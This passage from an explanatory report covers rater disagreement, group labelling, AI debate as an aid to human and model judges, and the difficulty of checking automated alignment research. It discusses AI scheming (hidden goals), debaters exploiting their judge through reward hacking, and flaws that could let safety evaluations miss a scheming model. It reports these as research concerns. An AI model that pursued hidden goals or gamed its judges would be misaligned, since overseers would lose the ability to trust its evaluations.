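| More context | Ambiguity | 21.4% | 25.7% |
| Guidelines from a group discussion | Disagreement | 22.2% | 11.2% |

Giving context for every item, however, raised disagreement by 2.1% for word similarity and 3.5% for toxicity, perhaps because the extra information gave people more to disagree about. Chen and Zhang recommend choosing the remedy case by case. A developer who tries this should also relabel some of the worst cases without a remedy, because cases chosen for being extreme tend to look less extreme when labeled again.

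The effect of giving raters extra time is harder to assess. AISI's research agenda lists it as an open question because raters who spend longer on each answer produce fewer labels.

Discussion lets raters correct misreadings and share what they know, but it can also change what they measure. In *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), people labeled sentences for prejudice against autistic people. Working alone, half of them labeled certain sentences as ableist but not anti-autistic. As a group, they called those sentences anti-autistic and stopped using the middle category. They also felt less confident about calling a sentence "not ableist" in front of others. The group's simpler labels no longer recorded a distinction that several members had made.

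Raters should record a private judgment before the discussion and another after it. The developer can then see who changed their mind, and an expert can check whether the changes were improvements.

### Debate

Debate between two AI models keeps the broad question but gives the rater more help. If one model cites the only study that found no kidney risk, the other can show the rater the rest of the studies.

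Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this in experiments with 507 people. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, such as mirror life. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. In a comparison condition, they questioned a single AI adviser who argued for one of the statements, which was sometimes the false one. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) made a similar comparison with claims about COVID-19. The table shows how often people chose correctly:

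| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Science and technology, one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| COVID-19, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19, one adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate helped in both studies and a single adviser didn't. This is encouraging, because a rater who reads one confident AI answer is much like someone with a single adviser. But accuracy after the science debates was only a little better than a coin toss. Carro and colleagues also write that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, could easily be due to chance.

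Groups did better. With a weighted vote, groups that read the debates went from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result of any group method tried with people. Discussion was riskier, because in panels whose members were alike, minorities with the right answer abandoned it more often than minorities with the wrong answer corrected theirs. In diverse panels, the pattern reversed.

Debate didn't reliably improve the accuracy of models acting as judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. A developer who plans to automate the judging therefore can't assume that results from human judges will hold for models.

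Earlier studies of debate also had mixed results. Carro and colleagues' review suggests that debate helps most when the debaters know something the judge doesn't, such as the contents of a document. When models were trained through debate, one study found that the debaters learned to exploit the judge, while another found less reward hacking than with ordinary training on an AI's feedback.

### When nobody has a trusted answer

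Step 3 assumes that experts can answer the broad question given enough time, but for some questions they can't. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a plan in which AI agents take over more and more of AI safety research. The research would end in an estimate of how likely the next AI is to be scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. Developers can't check this estimate by giving a possibly dangerous AI the chance to do serious harm.

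Bowkis and colleagues call such problems "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". A fuzzy task has no clear criteria for success, though people can still judge some of these tasks easily, such as whether a photo contains a bus. Fuzzy tasks become hard to supervise when people's judgment is also systematically wrong. Adding raters or applying the correction for unreliability would not reveal such mistakes.

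One response is to train an AI on an easier task and hope the skill carries over. In the paper's example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the easier one is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. Developers can score these predictions exactly. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, an AI could predict their results perfectly without being able to design a better test. To check whether the skill carried over, someone would have to judge the AI's experiments, which nobody can do reliably.

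Training could make this worse. If reviewers reward research that looks right to them, the remaining errors will tend to be ones they don't notice. AI agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a file a name that reveals the scheming test to the model being tested.

Another response is to split the judgment into parts that people can check. Bowkis and colleagues think this is useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole. But they say some parts will still need difficult judgments, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. They also say that combining the judgments of the parts is hard when their errors are related.

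Suppose ten papers find no sign of scheming, and each would miss a scheming AI 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten would miss it is about 6 in a million. But if they all rely on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and a false assumption would mislead all ten, the chance is at least 5%. Checking each paper separately wouldn't reveal the difference, and Bowkis and colleagues don't think existing forms of debate handle it well either.

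Bowkis and colleagues agree that human science has always had these problems and has made progress anyway, but they note that scientists usually discover their mistakes through later experiments. Developers who wrongly conclude that a dangerous AI is safe may not get a chance to correct the mistake. Health advice is closer to ordinary science, because researchers can eventually find out what happened to patients.

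Bowkis and colleagues suggest practicing on questions that have known answers but are hard for the people or AIs being tested. Non-experts could judge work that experts can check, so a developer could see whether a checklist or a debate brings the non-experts' judgments closer to the experts'. AIs could also work on research problems that people solved after the models' training data ends.

They also propose having one AI hide errors in research papers while a second team, with AI help, tries to find them. Like the edit test, this doesn't require anyone to know whether the original papers were right. It would show which planted errors reviewers miss, but a more capable AI might make errors that nobody thought to plant.
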